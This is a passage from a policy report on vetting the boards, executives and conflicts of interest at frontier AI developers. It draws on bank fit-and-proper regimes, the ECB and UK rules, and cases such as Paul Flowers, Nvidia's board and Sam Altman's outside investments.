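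Anthropic says the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Consultation may help them find suitable people, but it also lets managers object to difficult candidates, so an assessor should ask for the names of people the trustees considered and dropped.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected both. This makes the committee more independent of the founders than the full board, but it has fewer members than Nasdaq requires for an audit committee. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

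Investors can also have influence beyond their votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts filed with the prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent but let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Delaying a model could cost Anthropic revenue, so an assessor should work out whether a delay could also put that funding at risk.

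### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Control is simpler to trace in the other three companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with arrangements that keep founders in charge elsewhere. Those founders have no body like Anthropic's trust between them and the board.

Alphabet is the parent company of Google and DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which in 2025 gave them just over half of all votes. Most directors are independent under Nasdaq's rules, but the two founders can replace any of them by voting together. The directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, so they can give AI safety only part of their time. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. An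 assessor would therefore have to find out which safety decisions are referred to people outside DeepMind, and whether anyone on Alphabet's board sees them before a release.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive and held about 61 percent of the votes in 2025. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported an independent chair, but the proposal failed because of his shares. If Meta's board had a safety committee, Zuckerberg could vote its members off the board.

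The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to solve this problem at Facebook, now Meta, with a 2019 privacy settlement that required an independent privacy committee on the company's board. An independent nominating committee picks the members, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them. A vetting body could set the same conditions for a safety committee. Disputes over privacy continued, however, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order.

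xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how easily a stated purpose can vanish. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. It dropped that status by May 2024, and the change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, acquired xAI in February 2026. The assessor should therefore examine SpaceX's board, whose members also have rockets and satellites to oversee.

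Google, Meta and xAI promised independent board committees to oversee their AI controls when they signed the White House Accord. The table lists what an assessor would still need to find out about each of the five developers.

| Developer | Who can replace directors | Main question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's board | Does a release wait for the safety committee's approval, and can the committee stop a training run? |
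| Anthropic | The trust for three seats, shareholders led by the founders for three, the trust and the nominating committee for one | Who decides on a release if the trust and the founders disagree? |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Which of DeepMind's decisions reach the parent's board? |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Can he remove members of a safety committee? |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Do SpaceX's directors see the results of xAI's safety tests? |

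### Political pressure on Nvidia's directors

Directors can also come under pressure from people with no formal control over the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to, according to Lau and colleagues. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, as quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

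The directors also had a financial reason to change their minds. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after the resignation, and its shares rose by more than 31 percent on the day Huang returned. The chairman said the decision was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. Outsiders can't tell how much the political pressure mattered, and the directors may not be sure themselves.

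Nasdaq's tests would miss this kind of influence because they concern a director's ties to the company, but Basel's definition covers political influence. Board minutes might not reveal it. The vote to reinstate Huang was unanimous, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, so someone reading the minutes might not learn of the board's earlier reluctance. A vetting body could require directors to log any contact with officials about a pending safety decision. The log should include contacts with the vetting body's own staff, who could also pressure a board informally.

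### What the number of independent directors can show

Research on banks gives little reason to think that a company with more independent directors is safer. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) compared the pre-crisis boards of 296 large financial firms in 30 countries with the firms' stock returns from January 2007 to September 2008. Firms with more independent boards had worse returns.

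The study's explanation for the larger shareholder losses at firms with more independent boards is that these firms raised more new share capital during the crisis. New capital makes a bank less likely to fail, but selling shares at very low prices takes value from existing shareholders and protects lenders. The losses may therefore partly reflect prudent behaviour. The study measured losses to shareholders, while a vetting body for AI would care about harm to everyone else. It also can't prove that the boards caused the difference, because firms with more independent boards may have differed in other ways.

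Studies of bank boards have reached conflicting results on directors' financial expertise. Minton, Taillard and Williamson's *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) found that US banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because they were good for shareholders at the time. Hau and Thum's *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009) examined nearly 600 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks and found larger losses where boards had less experience of finance. Many of the inexperienced boards were at state-owned banks, though, so other features of state ownership could explain some of the losses.

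Expertise may help directors pursue whatever goal they already have, which would reconcile these findings. A former AI researcher on a safety committee would know to ask how many test runs the evaluators had discarded, but might also share the managers' confidence that the model was fine. Two separate questions are whether a particular director is competent and honest, and whether they hold shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed.

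A vetting body should set a minimum number of independent directors, because a board of managers can't check its own members. Above that minimum, a higher share of independent directors doesn't guarantee better oversight. Suppose eight of the nine directors at one developer are independent, but the founder can remove any of them and the chief executive decides which test results they see. At another developer, only four of seven are independent, but they have their own technical adviser, the founder can't dismiss them, and last year they delayed a release by six weeks. A rule that rewards a higher share would favour the first developer. The vetting body should instead require the assessor to record, for each independent director, who can remove them, what information they receive without going through managers, and which decision they last helped to change.

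## Assessing directors and senior executives

An assessor needs to know whether a director is competent and honest, as well as who can dismiss them. Bank supervisors check competence and honesty with a fit and proper test for each person. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs one for the 112 banks it supervises directly. British regulators run their own, and make each senior executive responsible for a written list of duties.

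### The ECB's five criteria

| Criterion | What the ECB wants to know | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Has the person done comparable work, recently and at a high enough level? | CV, descriptions of past posts, training plans |
| Reputation | Does anything in the person's record cast doubt on their honesty? | Criminal records, the person's own declaration, other regulators' files |
| Conflicts of interest and independence of mind | Do outside ties affect the person's judgment, and will they challenge colleagues? | Declared interests and relationships, past behaviour, interviews |
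| Time commitment | Can the person give the post enough days a year, with some to spare for a crisis? | A list of all other posts and the days each one takes |
| Collective suitability | Does the board as a whole understand the bank's business and risks? | A skills matrix and the bank's account of which gap the person fills |

Under the ECB's December 2021 guide, a proposed chief executive should have ten years of recent experience in banking or finance, much of it in senior management, and an ordinary non-executive director should have three years in high-level posts. The ECB presumes that anyone who meets the threshold for their role has enough experience. It looks more closely at those who fall short, but may still accept someone who brings knowledge the board lacks or who agrees to take training.

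The ECB presumes that a candidate has a good reputation unless it finds evidence to the contrary. That evidence can include a pending prosecution, or a senior role at a bank that broke the rules if the candidate ran the part responsible.

Independence of mind is the hardest criterion to assess. Supervisors can spot financial conflicts by setting limits on the sums involved, but a director with no outside ties may still never disagree with the chief executive. The best evidence is what the person did in earlier posts when they disagreed with a powerful colleague. Whether a director has enough time for the role is easier to check. EU law generally limits directors of significant banks to one executive and two non-executive posts, or to four non-executive posts.

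In 2025 the ECB received 1,672 fit and proper applications, about two-thirds of them for non-executive directors. It had concerns about at least one criterion in 41 percent of its assessments, most often time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. But it attached conditions or obligations to only 9 percent of its decisions. There were 27 conditions, which a person must meet to count as suitable, and 122 obligations, such as training. Neglecting an obligation doesn't by itself undo an approval. Banks withdrew 30 candidates after the ECB signalled serious doubts. The average case took 113 days.

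Until 2026, each EU country's law determined whether bank supervisors assessed a director before or after the person started work. A revised EU directive, which member countries had to apply from 11 January 2026, requires banks to assess candidates before they take up their posts, with narrow exceptions. Large banks must also send the supervisor an application for each proposed executive director or chair at least 30 working days before the start date. If the supervisor has concerns, it must try to resolve them with the bank. Countries apply the directive through their own laws, so the details can differ.

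A supervisor causes less disruption by objecting to a director before appointment, when the bank only has to return to its shortlist, than by objecting once the director is part of a working board.

### How Britain approves a senior manager

A British bank that wants to appoint a chief risk officer first assesses the candidate itself and writes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the person will answer for. It also keeps a map of all its senior managers' duties, so that a regulator can see whether any duty is shared or unassigned.

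The bank then obtains a criminal records check and asks the candidate's employers over the past six years for references. These must cover any disciplinary findings. The bank sends the application to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to approve it. For most firms other than banks and insurers, the FCA decides alone.

Either regulator may interview the candidate, but interviews are uncommon. The FCA held 183 for senior posts in 2017, a five-year high (Ellis, *FCA senior manager vetting interviews 'up 33%'*). In 2024 it interviewed 12 candidates for money laundering reporting officer (FCA, *Information on turnover of their MLRO*, 2024).

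The regulators have three months by law to decide, though they can pause this period while they wait for answers. They can approve the person, approve with conditions or a time limit, or refuse. Before refusing, they must issue a warning notice and let the bank and the candidate respond, and either can challenge a final refusal at a tribunal.

After approval, regulators can penalise the chief risk officer personally if the bank breaks a rule in an area that the statement assigns to her and they prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure the bank properly checked whether the supplier running the move was ready. An executive at an AI developer who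 accepts an evaluation team's word that a model has passed is in a similar position.

### The reforms of April 2026

The Treasury, the PRA and the FCA announced changes to this system on 22 April 2026. They aim to halve the burden it places on firms. The regulators could make some changes at once in their own rules, most of which took effect two days later:

- **Sudden vacancies.** A stand-in can do a senior job without approval for up to 12 weeks. Previously the regulator had to approve a successor within that time, but now the firm only has to apply within it. Firms asked for up to 26 weeks. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) refused, because a longer period would weaken firms' reasons to plan for succession. Stand-ins must now follow the conduct rules for senior managers.
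- **References.** A firm should consider disclosing a misconduct investigation that it never finished because the person left. The FCA also cut the expected time for supplying a reference from six weeks to four.
- **Criminal records.** A check can be up to six months old instead of three, and an approved manager moving within the same group doesn't need a new one.
- **Statements of responsibilities.** Firms can wait up to six months before sending regulators an updated statement, although they must keep their own copy current.

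Larger changes need an act of Parliament. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), regulators would be able to let firms fill some senior posts once the firms had checked the candidate and notified the regulator. Most firms that responded supported this because it would speed up routine appointments. A minority warned that a parent company could push an unsuitable person into a post if no outsider had to agree.

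The Treasury also wants firms to be able to request an approval with a time limit or condition. At present, regulators can impose one only by issuing formal warning and decision notices. The notices carry a stigma for the person, so regulators rarely use them even when a conditional approval would suit everyone. The third change would cut the legal deadline from three months to two, which regulators already almost always meet. The PRA's median time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

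### How many candidates fail

In the 2024–25 financial year the PRA approved 1,130 senior manager applications and the FCA approved 5,264, according to HM Treasury. More recent figures count all closed cases together, whether approved, refused or withdrawn. The figures in the FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* add up to 5,303 for the year, and the PRA's *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27* gives 313 for March to May 2026.

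In 2023/24, the last year with a usable breakdown, the FCA approved over 6,000 senior managers, and around 500 applications were withdrawn, rejected or refused, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024). The FCA's *Authorisations and operational efficiency* gives a success rate of 92 percent (6,252 out of 6,780), apparently for the same year, and adds that most of the rest withdrew. The FCA has since reported that withdrawals of all kinds fell from 809 in 2023/24 to 389 in 2025/26. It credits better-prepared applicants, though pressure on the regulator to approve people faster could have the same effect.

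The ECB's 30 withdrawals come to under 2 percent of its applications, about a quarter of the FCA's rate, but the difference doesn't measure how lenient each regulator is. The ECB counts only withdrawals that followed serious doubts, and it supervises large banks that can afford to screen candidates well. It gives no number for formal refusals in 2025. None of these figures show how many unsuitable people were approved.

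### How Paul Flowers came to chair a bank

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former Labour councillor, became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. He had worked at a bank for a few years when he was young and had joined the Co-operative Bank's board in 2009, but he had never held a senior job in finance. The Financial Services Authority, which then regulated British banks, interviewed and approved him. Regulators later told MPs they had known about the gap in his experience and had wanted the bank to have two deputy chairs with a background in finance.

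In June 2013 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers left. That November he told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when the true figure was about £47 billion. Soon afterwards a newspaper published a video of him buying drugs. He pleaded guilty to drug possession in 2014, and the FCA banned him from senior posts in the industry in 2018.

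In 2014 Sir Christopher Kelly, whom the bank and its parent had asked to investigate, blamed the bank's 2009 merger with the Britannia building society, poor capital planning, and weak governance, including a board without enough banking expertise. The Treasury Committee criticised the regulator for approving Flowers as chair. A better chair might not have saved the bank, since the merger happened before Flowers took the post, but might have noticed the trouble sooner.

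The interview doesn't seem to have tested whether Flowers could do the job. MPs heard that he had done well in the bank's psychometric tests, so he probably came across as capable. In 2013 a simple question about the size of his own bank exposed him, and an interviewer could have asked something similar in 2010. Regulators also rarely refused anyone. Between April 2007 and the end of 2012 they turned down 30 applications, or one in every 7,566, while firms withdrew more than 7,000, according to COVER's *Regulator approves 99.9% of workers since financial crisis*.

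The larger mistake was to let the deputies' experience make up for the chair's lack of it. A chair sets the agenda, decides when a discussion has gone on long enough, and speaks to the chief executive between meetings. A deputy who understands the accounts can't do much about an item that never reaches the agenda. A supervisor is supposed to consider the whole board, since no director knows everything, but an assessor should first set a minimum for each post and apply it.

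### Which posts to cover at an AI developer

A vetting body for AI should require its approval only for people who can start, stop or hide something dangerous. At most developers, these would be the chief executive, the chairs of the board and of the safety committee, and the executives in charge of research, product releases, security and risk. The developer could assess other directors itself and notify the vetting body, which could object. Staff below this level need a lighter check, like the yearly certificates that British firms issue to their own employees.

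Vetting people by job title can miss the person with real influence. The PRA now requires approval for a bank's controlling shareholder if that person has significant influence over its day-to-day management. A similar rule would cover Elon Musk at xAI whatever his title. The vetting body would have to decide beforehand what to do if it found a founder unfit, because a founder removed from an executive post would still have their shareholder votes.

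Each approved executive should have a statement of responsibilities specific enough to settle a dispute over who was responsible for what. "Responsible for model safety" is too vague. In the invented case of the discarded test runs, the chief risk officer's statement might make her responsible for ensuring that every test result sent to the board lists all the runs and explains why any were excluded. The board would then know whom to ask about the first twelve runs. The assessor should also check that she has the authority to carry out this duty. If the evaluators report to the product executive and the chief risk officer can't see their logs, she would be blamed for omissions she couldn't prevent.

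Personal liability can also make executives cautious in unhelpful ways. They may avoid writing down their doubts, or commission reports to protect themselves. The reasonable-steps test reduces this danger somewhat, because an executive who records a concern and acts on it has a defence if something still goes wrong.

### Experience and past conduct

It is sensible to expect a bank's chief executive to have spent ten years in a comparable post, but the same expectation would exclude almost everyone in frontier AI, because OpenAI was founded only in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. A vetting body could instead ask what a candidate has done that resembles the hardest part of the job. A prospective safety committee chair might have halted a drug trial, grounded an aircraft type or closed a reactor for repairs. A prospective head of security might have defended a network against a foreign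 intelligence service.

People from other industries would still need enough technical knowledge to question the staff. The assessor could give a candidate the one-page summary from the invented case and ask what is missing. A good candidate would ask how many times the team ran the test and whether anything changed between runs. The assessor could also ask a serving director which models staff are using internally and who can switch them off, which is similar to the question Flowers got wrong.

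Past conduct needs more care because there have been many accusations in the industry but few findings. In 2023, OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of a lack of candour, which a reputation test should cover. WilmerHale's review concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. A vetting body should reach its own conclusion after getting the full report, interviewing the former directors and letting Altman respond to what they say.

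When a developer breaks a safety commitment, it can be hard to tell who was responsible. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the time. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Even if the parliamentarians were right, an outsider couldn't tell which executive had chosen to release first and publish later. Statements of responsibilities would make it easier to identify who made such decisions in future.

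When an assessor can identify who was responsible for an unmet commitment, the most important facts are whether that person knew about it, whether they changed it openly beforehand or ignored it, what danger resulted, and what they did afterwards. An executive who announced in advance that a promised test was impossible, and explained why, showed better judgment than one who skipped it and said nothing. Misleading a board should weigh more heavily than missing a deadline, because directors and the vetting body both depend on what executives tell them.

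References from past employers would help, because senior staff often move between the same few companies. But references are useful only if people are free to speak. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A law on vetting should make such agreements void for anything said to the vetting body. It should also copy the British guidance on unfinished investigations, so that an executive can't escape a finding by resigning.

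### A skills matrix for a seven-member board

A skills matrix scores each director on the knowledge the board needs. In the invented example below, 0 means no relevant knowledge, 1 means the director can follow a discussion, 2 means they can challenge a specialist, and 3 means they have led such work. The four directors marked with an asterisk are independent. For each column, the vetting body requires at least two directors who score 2 or more, including at least one independent director.

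| Director | AI systems | Security | Hazardous operations | Audit and finance | Law and government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chief scientist | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner at a large investor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chair, a former bank executive* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Former nuclear regulator* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Former intelligence official* | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
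| Former government minister* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Directors scoring 2 or more** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Independent directors scoring 2 or more** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The counts at the bottom show the weakness in AI oversight, which column totals would not, because AI systems and finance would both score 8. Everyone who can challenge a specialist on AI is an executive whom the board is supposed to oversee, so none of the independent directors would probably ask about the missing test runs. Security also depends on one person, who might resign.

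The developer could fix both problems by replacing the former minister with a former head of an outside testing organisation who scores 3 on AI systems and 2 on security. Three directors would still score 2 or more on law and government. The minister may be able and honest, so the vetting body should record a gap in the board rather than a failure by the minister.

The new board would pass the collective test, but the chair and the former regulator would still score 0 on AI systems. If every director must score at least 1, the vetting body could approve these two on condition that they take training within, say, six months. It should set a higher minimum for whoever chairs the safety committee, and should not waive it because a colleague scores 3.

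The developer fills in the matrix itself and has an incentive to score its directors generously, so it needs to support each 2 or 3 with an example. For the intelligence official, this could be a breach he investigated and what he changed as a result. The matrix also can't record whether directors speak up, so a board of seven experts who always agree with the founder would still get excellent scores.

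### The talent pool, opinions and fairness

Few people have run safety or security at a frontier developer, and vetting could put some of them off. Firms told the Treasury that Britain's rules on personal accountability deter foreign candidates, particularly Americans. If the vetting body favours people it has already approved, it could also create a "closed shop", as one firm warned the PRA. Accepting experience from other industries and offering training to candidates who narrowly fall short both widen the pool. The workload would be manageable, since seven posts at each of five developers come to 35 people, and the British regulators approve more than 6,000 a year.

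Sudden departures are harder to deal with when the pool of candidates is small. A stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, as in Britain, but shouldn't be able to authorise a large training run or a release unless someone the vetting body has already approved also signs.

Another worry is that officials would judge candidates by their opinions. They could reject someone for calling fears of catastrophe exaggerated, or for taking those fears more seriously than the White House would like. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce the companies they regulate into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. The official in that case had headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which now oversees frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

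The vetting body should therefore ask what candidates have done and would do, not what they believe about AI. A candidate who doubts that AI is dangerous but has delayed a launch because a test was incomplete offers better evidence of independence than a worried candidate who has never done so. A candidate who says she would ignore a stop rule because rivals would ignore theirs is describing how she would do the job, so the body can count that against her. Published questions and written reasons would make it easier to catch an assessor who treats a belief as if it were conduct.

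A refusal can also end a career, and it is sometimes based on the word of a former employer with a grudge. The candidate should see the allegations and be able to answer them before anyone decides. The person who makes the decision shouldn't be the one who gathered the evidence, and the candidate should be able to appeal to a court or tribunal. Old and minor failings should stop counting after a fixed time.

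Most of these protections apply only if the case reaches a formal decision, and most weak candidates withdraw first. A company may drop its candidate to avoid a delay even when the candidate wants to contest the case. British law lets a firm withdraw an application only with the candidate's consent, a rule that a vetting body for AI could copy. The body could keep withdrawn candidates' names confidential and publish only how many withdrew after a warning and which criterion was in doubt. There are about 35 posts to fill, though, so outsiders might guess who withdrew, and the body may have to combine several years of figures.

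## Finding and limiting conflicts of interest

An able and honest executive may still have a financial reason to want a model released. A conflict of interest exists when someone's own interests could interfere with their duties, whether or not they act on those interests. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) treats a conflict as disqualifying a bank director only if it poses a material risk that the bank can't adequately prevent or reduce.

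Pay creates the most obvious conflicts at a frontier developer, and launch bonuses distort decisions more than shares do. In the invented case of the discarded test runs, the product executive's bonus depended on a launch before the end of the quarter. If the bonus was $1 million, launching a week late would have cost him all of it but hardly changed the value of his shares. Safety staff who are paid largely in stock also have a conflict, because a bad test result can lower the value of their shares.

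Other conflicts come from ties outside the company. A director may own part of a supplier or customer, or sit on the boards of two companies that do business with each other. An investor may also sell the developer its computing power, and so earn more from a larger training run whether or not the run is safe.

### Declaring interests and checking them

An assessor starts with a written declaration. The ECB expects a bank to report every actual, potential or perceived conflict, even those the bank considers harmless. The candidate lists debts to the bank, lawsuits against it, financial interests in it or in its customers, suppliers and competitors, and business ties from the past two years. The ECB's *Fit and proper Questionnaire* (2021) requires the candidate to confirm that the answers are accurate, promise to report material changes and authorise enquiries. Banks must tell supervisors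 immediately about new or changed conflicts that could affect a director's suitability, according to the ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026).

The declaration also covers personal relationships, which ownership records can miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president and board chair, Daniela Amodei, are siblings. The ECB's guide would presume a conflict, because its presumption covers any personal relationship between board members. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported on its governance, according to The Standard.

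The next step is to compare the declaration with the share register, bonus contracts and a list of everyone who pays the developer or receives money from it. Elon Musk's lawyer did something similar in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, presenting a court exhibit that listed chief executive Sam Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth over $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion and $633 million in the payments company Stripe, according to Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, which relays a Reuters report.

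Altman rejected Musk's allegations and testified that he had withdrawn from key discussions with companies he had invested in. He said he had been recused on both sides of a 2024 energy agreement between OpenAI and Helion and had not signed it.

OpenAI's directors couldn't have made this comparison in 2023, because they knew little about Altman's investments. Their successors adopted stricter conflict policies but never published the details, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Altman holds stakes in hundreds of start-ups, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line. An assessor should ask about such loans, because a borrower whose collateral loses value may suddenly need money.

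### Deciding whether an interest is material

The ECB's guide generally treats a shareholding of more than 1 percent, or another investment of equivalent value, as material. The same goes for debts to the bank above €200,000, excluding private mortgages, and for any loan that is in arrears or not on market terms. A summary table in the guide labels the same amounts "non-material", apparently by mistake. Supervisors can also find a material conflict below these thresholds.

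American rules on bank lending to insiders, set out in the eCFR's *Loans to Executive Officers, Directors, and Principal Shareholders of Member Banks*, are more mechanical:

- A loan must be on substantially the same terms as the bank offers to outsiders.
- A majority of the whole board must approve it in advance if it takes the insider's total borrowing above $25,000 or 5 percent of the bank's capital, whichever is higher. Any total above $500,000 needs approval regardless of the bank's size.
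- Loans to one insider generally can't exceed 15 percent of capital, plus another 10 percent if readily marketable securities fully back the additional amount.
- Loans to all insiders together generally can't exceed the bank's capital.

Separate rules cover a bank's dealings with its affiliates, which are mostly companies under common control with the bank. The Federal Register's *Transactions between member banks and their affiliates* (2002) gives the limits on loans and similar transactions as 10 percent of the bank's capital for any one affiliate and 20 percent for all affiliates combined.

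These percentages limit how much a bank can lose, so they don't transfer easily to a developer whose mistakes could hurt outsiders. The procedures transfer better. A developer could survey its insiders every year, as banks must, keep records of its dealings with them, and require disinterested directors to approve those dealings in advance.

### What a 2 percent fall would cost

A 1 percent threshold misses almost everyone at a very valuable company. Suppose a developer is worth $800 billion and a delayed release lowers its value by 2 percent, or $16 billion. The four people below are invented.

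| Person | Holding | Share of the company | Loss from the delay | Loss compared with cash pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, paid $1 million a year | $4 billion | 0.5% | $80 million | 80 years |
| Head of research, paid $800,000 | $200 million | 0.025% | $4 million | 5 years |
| Head of evaluations, paid $400,000 | $10 million | 0.00125% | $200,000 | 6 months |
| Independent director, paid $250,000 | $500,000 | 0.00006% | $10,000 | About 2 weeks |

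None of them reaches 1 percent, which would be worth $8 billion. A vetting body could instead treat a holding as material if a plausible delay would cost its owner more than a month's cash pay. This test would flag everyone in the table except the independent director. It would work badly for someone with a token salary, such as Altman, who was paid $66,000 in 2024, so the assessor should also consider total wealth.

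The 2 percent fall is an assumption, and the price might recover once the model came out. People who planned to keep their shares would then lose little. The conflict is stronger for those about to sell, as many OpenAI employees were when they threatened to leave in November 2023. An assessor should therefore ask when people plan to sell their shares as well as how much they hold.

Anthropic's founders each hold enough shares to meet a 1 percent threshold. One of them, Christopher Olah, leads research into how models work internally. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he was to keep about 239.5 million shares, including options and unvested stock, after selling some in the public offering. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* cites an unnamed earlier report that each founder could receive $250 million from the sale. This implies a price of about $74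 a share, which would value Olah's remaining holding at around $17.7 billion. A 2 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $350 million. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would greatly reduce their personal loss from such a fall, though the causes they support would receive less.

The threshold would miss Anthropic's outside directors. Before the listing, Financial Express reported a proposed $3 million share purchase involving Chris Liddell, a member of the safety committee. A charitable fund set up by the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, had expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Hastings couldn't take that money back, but he might still care how much the fund can give away. A vetting body could require safety committee members to have no financial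 stake in the company, as Anthropic intends for its trustees.

### Choosing a remedy

The table lists remedies from mildest to strongest. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it buys or sells.

| Remedy | When it is enough | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The interest is small, and colleagues can allow for it when they weigh the person's advice | The person makes the decision alone |
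| Recusal | The interest affects a few identifiable decisions, such as one supplier's contract | The interest affects most of the job |
| Blind trust | The trustee can readily sell the original investments and buy others | The owner knows the trustee still holds shares that nobody will buy |
| Sale | The interest is purely financial and a buyer exists | A family tie or a promised job remains |
| Exclusion from the post | Nothing milder would leave the person able to do the job | The person keeps the same influence as a founder or large shareholder |

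The ECB's examples of remedies include most of these, though not blind trusts, as well as closer monitoring, resignation from another post, and a cooling-off period. In February 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its securities counterpart consulted on new guidelines for bank directors. According to Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, the draft mentions a cooling-off period for a former chief executive who becomes chair. A similar period could apply to an AI developer's head of product who wants to join its safety committee.

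A chief executive can't step aside from every decision that affects the share price, so recusal works only for outside interests, and even then it has to cover more than the vote. Business Today reports that Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a Helion funding round, although he was recused from the formal decision. The round would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. If the $1.7 billion figure for Altman's stake in the court exhibit was based on the previous valuation, the round would have made the stake worth roughly $11 billion on paper. The proposal made some employees uneasy, and those who reviewed it doubted it was viable. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement that Altman was "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

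Under the American rules on insider loans, an interested director who joins the board's discussion or tries to influence the vote counts as having taken part in the vote. A similar rule for AI developers should also stop executives from proposing deals in which they have a personal interest or lobbying the staff who assess those deals. Otherwise, employees will know what their boss wants even if he leaves the room before the vote.

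Shared directorships are easier to end than financial stakes. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 while Helion and OpenAI were discussing a larger deal, but he would also have needed to sell his stake to remove the financial conflict. Selling can create a new conflict if the owner chooses the date, because a launch might raise the price. A trustee could choose the date instead, or it could be fixed in advance.

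### Investors who sell computing power

Anthropic's prospectus calls Google, Amazon and Microsoft "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. These roles give the companies different interests in how soon Anthropic launches a model. Google, for example, gains as an investor if Anthropic's next model sells well, but might gain as a competitor if the model is late. As a supplier, it receives an agreed minimum either way.

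Anthropic has limited these investors' formal influence. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares and that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer. But TechCrunch, as cited by Sostav, put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7 percent, above the contractual cap of 12 percent. The two figures may count different securities. An assessor should check in the contract what the cap covers, including whether it counts any loans that Amazon can convert into shares.

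Contracts can still make caution expensive. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $269 billion with the three companies over the next decade, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion. If a delay had cut those sales by 10 percent without reducing costs, Anthropic would have made an operating loss. Borrowing adds to the financial pressure. Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom help pay Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full amount were outstanding, the debt would grow by nearly $3.8 billion in a year.

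Limits like those on banks' affiliates would be hard to apply here because Google alone accounts for more than 40 percent of the promised spending, and few companies can supply computing power on this scale. A vetting body could instead ask for a clause that postpones spending and revenue targets whenever the safety committee delays a release. Suppliers would probably charge for such a clause, but the developer would then pay for some of the delay before any particular launch was at stake.

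### Pay for the people who check

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own jobs, regardless of how well the business they check performs. A board committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Senior staff's bonuses generally can't exceed their fixed salary, or twice that amount with shareholders' approval.

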